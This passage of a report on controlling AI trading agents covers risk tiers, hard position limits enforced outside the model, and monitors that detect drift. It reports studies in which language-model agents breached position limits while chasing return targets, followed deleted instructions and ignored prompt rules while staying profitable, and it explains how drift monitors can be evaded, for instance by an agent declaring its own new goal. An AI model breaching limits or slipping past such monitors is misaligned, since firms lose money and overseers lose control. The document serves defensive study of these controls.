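A firm can keep the Agency-Risk Index as a measure of capability and add exposure as a separate scale. The following table is an illustration, and a firm should scale the dollar bands to its own capital. Exposure means the gross exposure limit that the agent's owner requests rather than the agent's current holdings, which can grow. Each cell gives the share of that limit available at launch, how often software compares the agent with its baseline, and who approves the launch. These comparisons are in addition to any live order monitoring the law requires.

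| Index points | Limit under $1m | Limit of $1m to $25m | Limit above $25m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | Full limit; weekly; head of desk | Full limit; daily; head of desk and risk manager | Half; hourly; chief risk officer |
| 19 to 27 | Full limit; daily; head of desk | Half; hourly; head of desk and risk manager | Quarter; continuous; chief risk officer |
| 28 to 36 | Half; daily; head of desk and risk manager | Quarter; continuous; chief risk officer | Tenth, with a person approving every order; continuous; board risk committee |

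The example agent has 21 points and a $20m limit, so under this scheme it would have started with a $10m limit. The simple program with $100m now gets stricter treatment than the sophisticated agent with $10,000.

Every cell sets a hard limit as well as a monitoring frequency, because more frequent monitoring can't replace a smaller position. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this mathematically, showing that only prevention works when harm is irreversible and review can't intercept the action. Even when a firm can sell what an agent has bought, it can't undo the loss.

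Narayanan and Nagaraj also vary the amount of testing by tier. To build a baseline, they want at least 500 recorded examples of reasoning for agents in the strictest tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the most lenient. Software checks a strict-tier agent's instructions for unapproved changes every time the agent runs, but checks a lenient-tier agent's only weekly. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest these as defaults and don't derive them from trading losses.

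### Promotion, demotion and rescoring

Under ARIA, no agent gains authority automatically. A promotion needs documented human approval, evidence from stress or adversarial tests, a way to reverse the change and a time limit, after which the agent must qualify again. Material promotions also need independent validation. A firm can demote an agent immediately if the agent breaks a rule, if it repeatedly pushes against the limits of its authority, or if the collective behaviour of the firm's agents drifts. This asymmetry seems right, because a firm can restore an agent's authority after a mistaken demotion but may not notice a mistaken promotion until it has lost money.

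A clean record is weaker evidence for promotion than it looks. If an agent trades for 250 days, about a year, without a serious fault, its true rate of serious faults could still be as high as three a year at 95% confidence, assuming faults occur independently and at a constant rate. Profit may be even weaker evidence, because an agent that takes too much risk can do well in a rising market. Stress tests can show how the agent behaves in conditions that its record doesn't include. If the agent has so far needed approval, the firm should also check how often reviewers corrected it and whether they were paying attention.

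All this evidence applies to the agent as it was when the firm collected it. Hsu and colleagues tie their assessment to a particular deployment, including the model version, tools, credentials and surrounding software. The assessment would normally become void if, for example, the firm used the agent in a new field, let it take a more consequential type of action, removed a critical control, or installed a new model that could alter the behaviour it tested. A new model version can respond differently to the same news even if its developer describes it as an improvement.

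A new tool needs the same scrutiny, and the Agency-Risk Index alone may not reflect its importance. If the example agent becomes able to trade options, its tool-coordination score can stay at 2 and its index at 0.58. But options can produce losses much larger than the initial outlay, so the firm should reassess the agent's exposure as well as its capability.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose the strictest rule for model changes. They would suspend an agent as soon as its underlying model changes, discard its baseline, and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. They allow no exceptions in the two stricter tiers. They would also suspend an agent whenever its prompt differs from the registered version.

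Suspending a trading agent mid-trade brings back the problem of unhedged positions. ATLAS, the research system that rewrites its central agent's prompt, would stop after every rewrite. A firm can avoid some of these interruptions by fixing the model version, where the developer allows it, and testing the replacement before switching. Hsu and colleagues offer a more practical approach for smaller changes, separating those that void an assessment from those that need partial retesting and those that have no effect.

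### Whether tiering reduces losses

None of these papers tests whether sorting agents into tiers reduces trading losses. Wang and colleagues tested how well MI9 detects violations. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents to see how one agent's failure spreads to others and whether their monitor detects drift.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare similar work with and without bounded authority, introduce faults on purpose, and measure how often and how badly agents break their limits. It would also count unnecessary restrictions, delays and lost business. They warn that a bank testing its own controls has an incentive to find them effective, so they want the bank to register its hypotheses in advance and give outside academics the right to publish whatever the result.

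Comparing losses between tiers could mislead a firm about whether its controls work. The strictest tier contains the riskiest agents, which might lose the most money even if the controls work well. It would be fairer to compare agents just above and below a cut-off, such as those with 27 and 28 points, though few firms are likely to have enough of them.

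## Setting position-size limits that the agent cannot change

A risk tier sets a dollar limit for an agent, such as the $20m cap on gross exposure in the running example. Within that limit, the agent could still put all $20m into one stock, or buy and sell the same $1m of shares a hundred times in a day. Firms therefore combine several limits, so that each covers something the others miss.

### Seven kinds of limit

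The settings in this table are illustrations for the example agent, assuming that its account has $10m of its own capital.

| Limit | What it caps | Example setting | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | The value of one order | $250,000 | A large position built from many small orders |
| Per position | The holding in one asset | $2m | Ten positions that all fall together |
| Gross exposure | All long and short positions added up | $20m | How volatile the assets are |
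| Leverage | Gross exposure divided by the account's capital | 2 times | An error in the capital figure |
| Concentration | The share of exposure in one sector or event | 30% of the gross limit | Links between assets in different categories |
| Order rate | The number of orders per minute | 10 | A few orders that are much too large |
| Daily loss | The loss since the start of the day | $300,000 | A slow loss spread over weeks |

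The leverage limit can allow too much exposure if the account's capital is misreported. In the running example, if a faulty data feed overstates the $10m of capital as $15m, a limit of 2 times allows $30m of exposure instead of $20m. Leverage can also rise without any trading. An account with $10m of capital and $18m of shares has a leverage of 1.8. If the shares fall by 12%, they are worth $15.84m, the capital is down to $7.84m and leverage is just over 2. The software cannot prevent this by blocking orders, because no order caused it.

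A limit on each position can also leave an account exposed to correlated bets. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Software prevented each model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market. Because this cap applied to each market separately, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 still lost 9% of its account in less than six hours on 11 February, when several correlated bets settled against it together.

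Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, lost 25.3% in the first 34 days, declining steadily by an average of about 0.9% a day. A daily loss limit of 3% would do little against daily losses that small. A drawdown limit would work better because it doesn't reset each day. An order-rate limit wouldn't have helped the model with the worst result, which lost 30.8% even though it traded least often, only 129 times.

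### What the software has to count

A position limit can fail even when the number is sensible, because the software compares it with the wrong total. Suppose the agent holds $1.4m of a share, the limit is $2m, and the agent sends five orders for $500,000 each before any of them executes. (The firm has set a higher per-order limit here.) If the software counts only what the account already holds, each order looks acceptable, since it would bring the position to $1.9m. If all five execute, the account holds $3.9m. The correct test includes unexecuted orders:

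current position + unexecuted buy orders + new order ≤ limit

The first order passes this test and the second fails. The software must also calculate the room left under the limit and reserve it in a single step, or two orders that arrive at the same moment could both use the same room.

The firm has to decide whether to measure a position at its purchase cost or its current value. Zhang and colleagues used cost, so their 15% cap would let a model spend $1,500 of a $10,000 account on contracts at 20 cents each. If the price rose to 60 cents and nothing else changed, the contracts would be worth $4,500, or about 35% of the account, without breaching the cap. Measuring current value avoids this, but a rising price can then take a position past its limit without any new order. In either case, the software should allow orders that reduce an oversized position, because a check that rejected every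 order from an account above its limit would prevent the agent from correcting the breach.

The limit also has to cover every way the agent can trade. If the agent can open a second account, use another broker or delegate trades to subagents, the software has to add those positions together.

### Scaling positions to volatility

A fixed dollar cap allows the same position in a quiet share and a volatile one. Many trading firms adjust for this by giving each position a risk budget, the amount it may gain or lose on a typical day, and dividing by the asset's volatility:

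position = risk budget ÷ volatility

With a daily risk budget of $15,000, the agent can hold up to $1.0m of a share with a daily volatility of 1.5%, because $15,000 ÷ 0.015 = $1,000,000. If volatility drops to 1.0%, the limit rises to $1.5m. In both cases, a one-standard-deviation daily move in the share price changes the value of the position by $15,000.

The agent in the running example appears to follow this rule with a budget of $20,000, if the harmless explanation of its behaviour is right. If the firm had enforced the same rule from outside, using its own volatility data, the rule would have given $1.0m when volatility was 2%. A ceiling 40% above that figure would have allowed for the normal variation in the agent's positions and still blocked a $1.5m position. When volatility dropped to 1.3%, the ceiling would have risen enough to let the larger positions through. The limit would therefore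 have stopped the increase caused by the faulty account value and allowed the justified one, but only if the firm's data didn't come from the feed that misled the agent.

Volatility scaling has its own problems. Estimates are based on past prices, so they lag behind sudden changes. Suppose a share has moved by about 1% a day for 19 days and then moves by 3%, at the start of a period in which 3% is normal. The 20-day estimate rises only to about 1.2%:

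√((19 × 1² + 3²) ÷ 20) = √1.4 ≈ 1.18

The rule then permits a position of about $1.27m, although a volatility of 3% would justify only $500,000. Measuring volatility over a shorter period makes the limit react faster but also fluctuate more.

In very calm markets, the limit can become too high. At a volatility of 0.3%, the $15,000 budget would permit a $5m position when a shock could do the most damage. A firm can set a minimum volatility for the software to use, such as 0.75%, which caps the position at $2m. A separate dollar cap also limits the position, and it continues to work if the volatility data fails. If rising volatility pushes the limit below what the agent already holds, the firm must decide whether to sell or only stop further purchases.

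Budgets for single positions also don't add up neatly. If ten long positions each have a daily volatility of $15,000 and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the volatility of the whole account is:

$15,000 × √(10 + 90ρ)

This gives about $47,000 if the shares move independently, $111,000 if the correlation is 0.5 and $150,000 if they are perfectly correlated. Correlations often rise in a crisis, so the firm needs a limit on the whole account as well as on each position.

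### How agents size positions when they choose for themselves

Data from DX Research Group (DXRG), which runs trading agents on cryptocurrency markets, gives little reason to expect that a capable agent will adjust for volatility on its own. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two of the group's fleets. In the first, 3,505 agents traded real ether, a cryptocurrency, for 21 days in February and March. The second ran from June to August and traded perpetuals, which are contracts that track an asset's price and have no expiry date. Most of its accounts were simulated, with $10,000 of pretend money and live prices. The findings on leverage and exits below come from this second fleet.

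Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the market's volatility over the 24 hours before entry. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile. Median leverage was 5.0 times in every group, and the median position was larger in the most volatile group ($5,000) than in the least volatile ($3,500).

At a leverage of 5, a price move of roughly 20% against a position uses up the money behind it, and the exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, the position. In the calmest group, hourly volatility was about 0.31%, which is 1.5% a day if hourly moves are independent, so a 20% move would be about 13 standard deviations. In the wildest group, daily volatility was about 8.6%, so the same move was only 2.3 standard deviations. To keep the risk equal, an agent using a leverage of 5 in the calmest markets would have had to reduce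 it to about 0.9 in the wildest.

Results were worse in volatile markets. The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the least volatile group and 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median return fell from −0.11% to −0.98%. Returns still declined when Barton and colleagues excluded liquidations, so liquidations alone don't explain the decline. Only 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74% of the gross loss. A limit that affected only a few positions could therefore have reduced losses substantially.

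The agents' leverage depended mostly on how their owners had configured them. Owners set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step up added about 0.4 to leverage. DXRG also changed the prompt to require agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and sized their positions no differently. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without. Barton and colleagues think the agents stated the distance when they already intended an aggressive trade, so the difference doesn't show that the calculation caused losses.

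A mechanical rule worked better. Barton and colleagues compared actual results with those from a bracket, a pair of exit orders attached when a position opens. One order closes the position after a 2% loss and the other after a 4% gain. The bracket improved results by 39 basis points (0.39%) per position, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding very large losses. The bracket reduced losses, but none of the 16 exit policies they tested was profitable. The best still lost about 0.1% per position, although its uncertainty range included a small profit.

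The simulation probably understates the danger of high leverage, because it charged no slippage or funding costs and liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would. The fleet did include some real-money accounts, which the analysis pooled with the simulated ones. DXRG has an interest in the subject because it builds the software around the agents, but it reported the unflattering result that neither fleet could predict prices well enough to profit.

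### A limit in the prompt and a limit on the order path

A firm can write "never hold more than $2m of one company's shares" in an agent's prompt, which the model processes along with its profit target, the news and its notes on past trades. The model will often comply, but the prompt alone can't block an order that breaks the limit. A hard limit in the software that orders pass through applies even if the model misinterprets the instruction, loses track of it or generates a reason to make an exception.

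Prompts do influence behaviour. When owners in DXRG's second fleet specified leverage in their strategy text, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely (rank correlation 0.84). But instructions conflict, and it can be hard to predict which one an agent will follow. In the first fleet, the trading-activity slider overrode what owners had written. In the second, written strategies routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider, and agents traded far more often than their settings suggested. Such a slider looks like a hard limit to its owner even when it only influences the model.

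An agent can also keep following old instructions. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing the text three weeks later. A firm that lowers a limit in the prompt could have the same problem if the agent's memory contains the old figure.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight language models in simulated economic jobs, including portfolio management with a position limit. All eight models refused every time the user asked them to breach the limit. But when the agent had a return to achieve and nobody asked for a breach, two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two more did so in over 30%.

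An agent that refuses a tester's request to break a rule recognises that the request is improper, but it may still break the rule when a larger position would help it reach its target. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods while raising their performance targets, and some that followed the rules at first later broke them. The eight models included GPT-5.4 and several older ones, so newer models may do better.

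Agents can also break their rules when trading at live prices. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on five models for about 30 days in April and May, using simulated money and live share and cryptocurrency prices. In one set-up, the instructions divided the trading rules into hard constraints and softer preferences, and separate software checked each decision afterwards. The agent using GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of only 68% on the hard constraints, yet it made 5.7%, almost the best return in that set-up. An owner looking only at profits would have had no reason to suspect that the agent was breaking its rules.

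In their Kalshi experiment, Zhang and colleagues enforced the 15% cap and a check that each model could pay for its trades, but left other decisions about size to guidance in the prompt. They didn't measure how often the models disregarded that guidance, which would have been difficult because advice to size a position according to conviction, timing and risk sets no numerical limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore go further than the experiment's evidence when they write in *Beyond Forecasting* that its prompt-level risk guidance was "frequently ignored" and that only the hard-coded constraints held.

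The experiment does show that models with the same prompt took very different risks. The largest loss on a single settled position was $928 for Grok 4.20 and $124 for GPT-5.2. With the enforced cap in place, all six models lost between 16% and 31% overall. The cap limited how much a model could stake on one market, but it couldn't improve the model's forecasts.

*Beyond Forecasting* presents an alternative called Raven, an agent in which a language model makes the forecasts and ordinary software sets the stakes. The software caps each trade, total exposure and the amount at risk on one event. It also closes positions that lose too much and blocks new ones after a large drawdown. Wang, Wang and their co-authors replayed archived forecasts under different trading rules. Staking the same amount on every apparently profitable forecast lost 10.7% of the money staked. Staking more on the forecasts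 with the largest apparent advantage lost 55.5%, because some of the most confident forecasts were wrong. Raven's full set of rules made 15.9%.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limits, because Raven also filtered out weak forecasts and used a different sizing formula. It made only 42 trades in the replay. The 55.5% loss is more useful for setting limits because it shows what can happen when stakes rise with a model's confidence and that confidence is misplaced.

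Many research systems have no enforced loss limit. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated 15 academic trading agents and audited the code of the seven that had released it, none of which enforced a loss limit outside the language model. In the paper's simulated market, a few hundred agents modelled on the behaviour of three language models caused and amplified flash crashes, and the exchange's trading pause did not catch them. Hard limits combined with a fast control path that bypassed the language model stopped the crashes.

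DXRG reached a similar conclusion from its first fleet of agents, which traded real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (T.J., 2026) attributes the agents' reliability partly to the software around the model, including settings with fixed formats, policy checks and guards on execution.

### Agents that mostly kept to their stops

The most favourable evidence comes from Hygentra, a company that sells AI trading agents and, like DXRG, studied its own. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,627 closed positions that four agents took between February and August, of which 2,144 were simulated and 483 involved real orders. The language model chose each position's asset, direction, stop and target, and separate software, which the paper calls the engine,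 carried out the entry and exit.

Across all losing trades, 97.5% of the gross loss fell within the declared stops. If a position has a stop at 1% and loses 1.2%, 1.0 percentage point counts as inside the stop and 0.2 as outside. The agents also didn't widen their stops after losing trades, which people sometimes do to win their money back.

These figures measure the engine's behavior more than the model's self-control, because the engine closed the positions. The calculation also adds percentages rather than dollar amounts, so a $100 position counts as much as a $100,000 one. The records lack the position size in about 89% of cases. The agents could have doubled their positions after every loss without changing the 97.5% figure.

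Hygentra also used the prompt to limit each agent to five open positions. In 23 of 24 runs, the agent stayed within the limit. In the other, it reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days. The limit evidently didn't block that agent's orders, although Naja and colleagues describe it as "enforced rather than intended." It also didn't restrict the size of positions, so five could be worth $5,000 or $5m.

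From 13 to 25 August, while Hygentra was moving its infrastructure, a configuration setting disabled the engine's stops and targets. The agents were placing real orders at the time, and the period included the largest upward price move in the sample. Thirty positions closed by other means. Without those trades, one agent's small overall gain becomes a loss, so the outage happened to help it. Having no stops during a sharp price move could just as easily have caused a large loss.

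Following the rules didn't guarantee a profit either. The busiest agent made 1,507 of the trades and kept 95.7% of its gross loss within its stops, but lost an average of 0.043% per trade. When Naja and colleagues recalculated its results as if every loss had stopped exactly at the declared level, it still lost an average of 0.023% per trade.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

The most expensive example of a limit that blocked nothing involved conventional software at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, describes the failure.

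In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router, the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and hadn't tested the function afterwards.

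On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server and set off the old function, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5bn of unwanted long positions and $3.15bn of short ones, and ultimately lost more than $460m.

Knight had a $2m gross position limit on the 33 Account, the internal account where the unmatched trades collected. But Knight hadn't connected the account to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure, so the router kept sending orders. The total of $6.65bn was more than 3,000 times the account's limit. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, Knight would have passed $2m in about one second.

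Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades had executed. It raised no automatic alerts about financial exposure and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account at the market open, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function there as well.

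Knight's other checks screened orders before they reached the router, so they could not catch a fault inside it. Knight had no adequate control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An AI trading agent could have the same gap if the firm checks the agent's $200,000 order and then passes it to an execution module that splits it into smaller ones. A fault in that module could send the smaller orders repeatedly, and none of them would be checked. The final check therefore belongs after the last software that can create or change an order.

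The SEC also found that position limits for some of Knight's trading groups did not count outstanding orders, the error described earlier. Knight could have built a better control, since one trading group had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12m to settle the charges, far less than its trading loss (SEC, 2013).

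### Keeping the limits connected

Knight and Hygentra each had a control that nothing enforced. DXRG had a similar failure. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 newly opened positions had no protective exit order, because the system had reached a quota on such orders and didn't retry. Barton and colleagues propose opening a position and placing its protective order in a single operation, so that neither can go through without the other.

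If the limit software stops responding or its price data is out of date, the order path should reject new orders that would increase exposure. The agent's login should not have permission to change the limits or the settings that turn them on. People who do have permission should need a second person's approval to raise a limit, but one person should be able to lower it in an emergency. The firm should compare the live settings with the approved ones every day, which would probably have revealed Hygentra's disabled stops on the first day instead of the thirteenth.

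Comparing settings doesn't prove that the connection works. The firm can test the connection by sending an oversized order along the real path to a simulated exchange and confirming that the software rejects it. The firm should repeat the test after every change to the software between the agent and the market, including changes that seem unrelated to limits.

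## Telling a fault from a legitimate change of strategy

The agent in the running example has raised its average position from $1.0m to $1.5m and is still $5m below its gross limit, so the hard limits don't block its trades. To find out whether something is wrong, the firm has to compare the agent's trading with its baseline and then explain the difference. Software can do the comparison fairly well, but the explanation usually depends on other information, such as market volatility, the true value of the account, or whether someone approved a change.

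### How MI9's detector works

MI9, the framework by Wang and colleagues, keeps a separate baseline for each goal the agent has stated. An agent that is cutting risk before an election trades differently from one that is optimising a portfolio, so one baseline for both would be too broad to reveal much about either. For each goal, the software records how often each type of event occurs, which tools the agent uses and in what order. It then looks for changes in behaviour while the goal stays the same.

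For events that fall into categories, the detector uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. It is 0 bits if they are identical and 1 bit if they have nothing in common. Suppose that 60% of an agent's events are normally data requests, 30% are plan revisions and 10% are orders, and that the latest shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The midpoint between the two sets is 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. The software measures how far each set is from the midpoint and averages the two results:

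baseline: 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.20) ≈ 0.054

latest: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.55) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.20) ≈ 0.042

divergence = (0.054 + 0.042) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.048 bits

This divergence looks small, even though the share of orders has tripled. Whether it is unusual depends on the number of events. With 20 independent events in each set, chance alone would produce a divergence at least this large about a quarter of the time. With 200 in each, it would do so less than once in 100,000 comparisons. A fixed cut-off would therefore give too many false alarms for agents with few events and miss real changes in agents with many.

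Event shares would probably not reveal the problem in the running example. The agent holds the same number of positions and may be making the same mix of data requests, plans and orders, in which case the divergence is zero.

MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney U test for continuous measures, such as position size. Wang and colleagues mention response times and resource consumption, but the test works for dollars too. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a count of pairwise wins. For example, an agent might have five baseline positions of $0.8m, $0.9m, $1.0m, $1.1m and $1.2m, and five recent ones of $1.15m, $1.4m, $1.5m, $1.6m and $1.85m. When each recent position is compared with each baseline one, the recent position is larger in 24 of the 25 pairs. If nothing had changed, it would be larger in about half, and a result at least this lopsided,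 in either direction, would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time.

The test uses only the order of the values, so a $19m position would count no more than the $1.85m one. It can also miss a change in spread. If an agent replaced ten positions of about $1m with five tiny ones and five huge ones, the tiny ones would rank below the old positions and the huge ones above them, so the test would show little difference. A firm should also track the largest position and the spread.

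MI9 repeats these comparisons over a sliding window of recent activity and adjusts its thresholds to past variance. If the baseline slides forward too, the comparison can miss slow growth. Suppose positions grow by 1% a day and the firm compares the average of the last 5 days with the average of the 20 days before them. The recent average is always about 13% higher, so if that gap doesn't trigger an alert in the first few weeks, it never will, even though positions grow by half in 41 days. A second, fixed baseline from the time of the agent's approval would reveal the growth.

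### Measuring the deviation in risk as well as dollars

In an example for an investment bank, Wang and colleagues set the alert threshold for a top-tier trading agent at two standard deviations "from strategy", without specifying what to measure. If the firm in the running example measures position size in dollars, the baseline is $1.0m with a standard deviation of $0.2m, so the threshold is $1.4m. The new average of $1.5m is above it. The alert correctly identifies a deviation but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

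Volatility does. To use rounder figures than before, suppose the shares had a daily volatility of 1.5% during the baseline period.

| | Baseline | Now, if volatility fell to 1.0% | Now, if volatility is still 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | $1.0m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| One-standard-deviation daily move in a position | $15,000 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Loss if all ten shares fall by 10% | $1.0m | $1.5m | $1.5m |

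If volatility fell to 1.0%, each position carries the same risk as before, as expected from a sound adaptation. If volatility did not change, risk rose by half with no market reason, and the firm should look for a fault. The account value is a good place to start. If the firm's records show an account value of $10m but the agent's log shows that it sized its positions using $15m, the data feed is the cause. As with a volatility-scaled limit, the firm must get its volatility and account value figures from outside the agent's feed.

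Steady risk makes the harmless explanation more likely but doesn't prove it. DXRG's agents, described earlier, used the same median leverage regardless of market volatility, so larger positions in a calmer market could be a coincidence. The firm can check whether the agent reduced its positions the last time volatility rose, as it should have if it adjusts for volatility.

The last row of the table shows why the dollar measure is still necessary. A sudden 10% fall costs $1.5m, however calm the market was the week before. A firm should therefore measure deviations in both dollars and risk. If only the dollar measure triggers an alert, the firm should check whether market conditions explain it. An alert on the risk measure is stronger evidence that something is wrong.

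### Two errors in a goal-based test

MI9's goal-based test can flag an agent for adapting well. In Wang and colleagues' position-size example, the agent's goal stays "portfolio optimization". An agent that bought more because volatility fell would trigger the same alert and tighter limits, since its goal wouldn't have changed either. A goal this broad doesn't specify what the agent should do when the market changes. The firm could keep separate baselines for calm, normal and turbulent markets, but each would contain less data, and the turbulent one might cover only a few days.

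The test can also misclassify harmful behaviour as a legitimate change of strategy. An agent might declare a new goal of "capturing momentum" and then double its positions. Wang and colleagues anticipate this, so MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the declared change fits the agent's behaviour and outside circumstances, and it keeps monitoring for manipulation of the goal. But an agent that declares an aggressive goal and then trades aggressively is consistent even if nobody at the firm wanted the change. It would be safer to select baselines using only goals that a person has approved, and to treat a goal that the agent declares for itself as a deviation.

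An agent's trades may not match its stated goal either. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models in a simulated stock market where an agent could pursue either profit or low emissions. All but the oldest model kept to the profit goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to abandon it. But several of these models continued the oldest model's drift when they took over from it. In a harder version, the goal had already switched from emissions to profit before the takeover. Most models recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares already in the portfolio. Their stated goals would have looked correct in a log, even though much of the money was still invested for the old goal.

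In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the prompt halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A detector that compared them with their old baselines would have missed this fault because their behavior had not changed. After an approved change of strategy, a firm should therefore also check that the agent's trading has changed as expected. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle such changes better.

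### Watching how decisions respond to the market

Comparing position size with volatility is a simple case of a more general method, which tracks how an agent's decisions respond to its inputs. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, tested a version on synthetic data. Their trading rule starts from a signal and reduces the position when trading costs are high:

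position = signal − θ × cost, kept between −1.5 and 1.5

Here θ is how strongly the system reacts to costs, and its approved value is 0.2. In period 300 of 500 it jumps to 1.2, as if the system had learned to react to costs far more strongly than anyone had validated. Every position stays within the limit and profits need not fall, so neither a hard limit nor a profit report would reveal the change. But the covariance between cost and position, which measures how they move together, goes from −0.20 to about −0.90.

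The simpler of the two monitors uses only the recorded costs and positions, so a firm could apply it to a vendor's agent from the first day. It raised an alarm 55 periods after the change. The second monitor reruns the trading rule with different costs while holding the signal fixed, which removes the noise that the signal adds. It raised an alarm after 7 periods. In 810 further simulations with varied settings, the second monitor detected every change. The simpler one detected nearly all of them but took about three times as long.

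Rerunning a language-model agent is less reliable because its answer can change for no apparent reason. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded market situations three times each and required the model to choose a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%, with no measurable effect on the quality of the decisions. A firm would need many reruns to distinguish a change in the agent from this ordinary variation. The method is better suited to conventional software that turns an agent's forecasts into positions, because the exact calculation assumes that decisions come from optimising a fixed objective. Aldridge and Krawciw tested only abrupt changes, so their results don't show how long either monitor would take to detect a gradual one.

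### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. Their software converts each chain of reasoning into a vector, averages the vectors from approved examples, and measures the angle between that average and the average of the 100 latest vectors. The approved examples must cover the agent's tasks, including unusual cases, and be reasonably consistent with one another. People must have checked at least 10% of them and judged the reasoning acceptable.

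This could reveal a change in approach before it affects positions, but it might give the wrong result for both explanations in the running example. An agent with a faulty account value could put a tenth of the account into each share while reasoning exactly as before. An agent responding properly to lower volatility could write something new and trigger an alert. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

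Market stress may also change the text. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) examined agents' plans around the largest drawdown in simulations on historical data. A simple classifier distinguished plans written before the drawdown from normal ones with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence comes from a handful of runs, and the paper doesn't claim a universal pattern. Still, the result suggests that a baseline taken only from calm months could make an ordinary reaction to a falling market look like a fault.

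### False alarms when nothing has changed

Any threshold tight enough to be useful will sometimes trigger by chance. If a daily measure follows a normal distribution, it is more than two standard deviations from its average on 4.55% of days. Over 252 trading days, that gives:

0.0455 × 252 ≈ 11.5 false alarms a year

That figure is for one measure of one agent. A threshold of three standard deviations reduces false alarms to about 0.7 a year but takes longer to detect a real fault. If a fault shifts the measure by one standard deviation and daily values are independent, the lower threshold would trigger after about 6 trading days on average and the higher one after about 44. A firm can also wait for a deviation to persist before acting. Its reviewers' time will limit how many alarms it can investigate.

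The formula can greatly underestimate the rate of false alarms. Aldridge and Krawciw's rerunning monitor had a threshold four standard deviations above its average, which normally distributed data would exceed about 0.003% of the time, but it gave false alarms in about 1% of periods. If each period were a trading day, that would be 2.4 false alarms a year instead of one in about 125 years. The likely reasons are that the monitor's readings weren't normally distributed and that it estimated their usual range from a limited record.

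Trades made on the same day aren't independent, because the same market conditions affect them all. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as a separate observation made their uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. If an agent opens 50 positions in four days, a Mann-Whitney test on all 50 will overstate the evidence for a change. Comparing daily averages is more reliable, but it requires weeks of data.

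A calibration mistake can do even more damage. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare a baseline of 500 examples with the latest 100. A common way to set the threshold for flagging a change is to split the baseline into two halves of 250 and measure how much they differ by chance. This makes the threshold too tight, because an average of 100 examples is noisier than an average of 250. In their simulation, it flagged unchanged top-tier agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

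When calibrated with samples of 500 and 100, the monitor cleared all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven altered ones. However, the vectors were synthetic and the alterations were large. A firm can check its own detector for false alarms by running it over a period when the firm knows the agent was working properly and counting the alarms.

### MI9's evaluation

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations, while two combinations of existing monitoring tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%. These results are little evidence of whether MI9 would detect a trading agent gradually buying too much.

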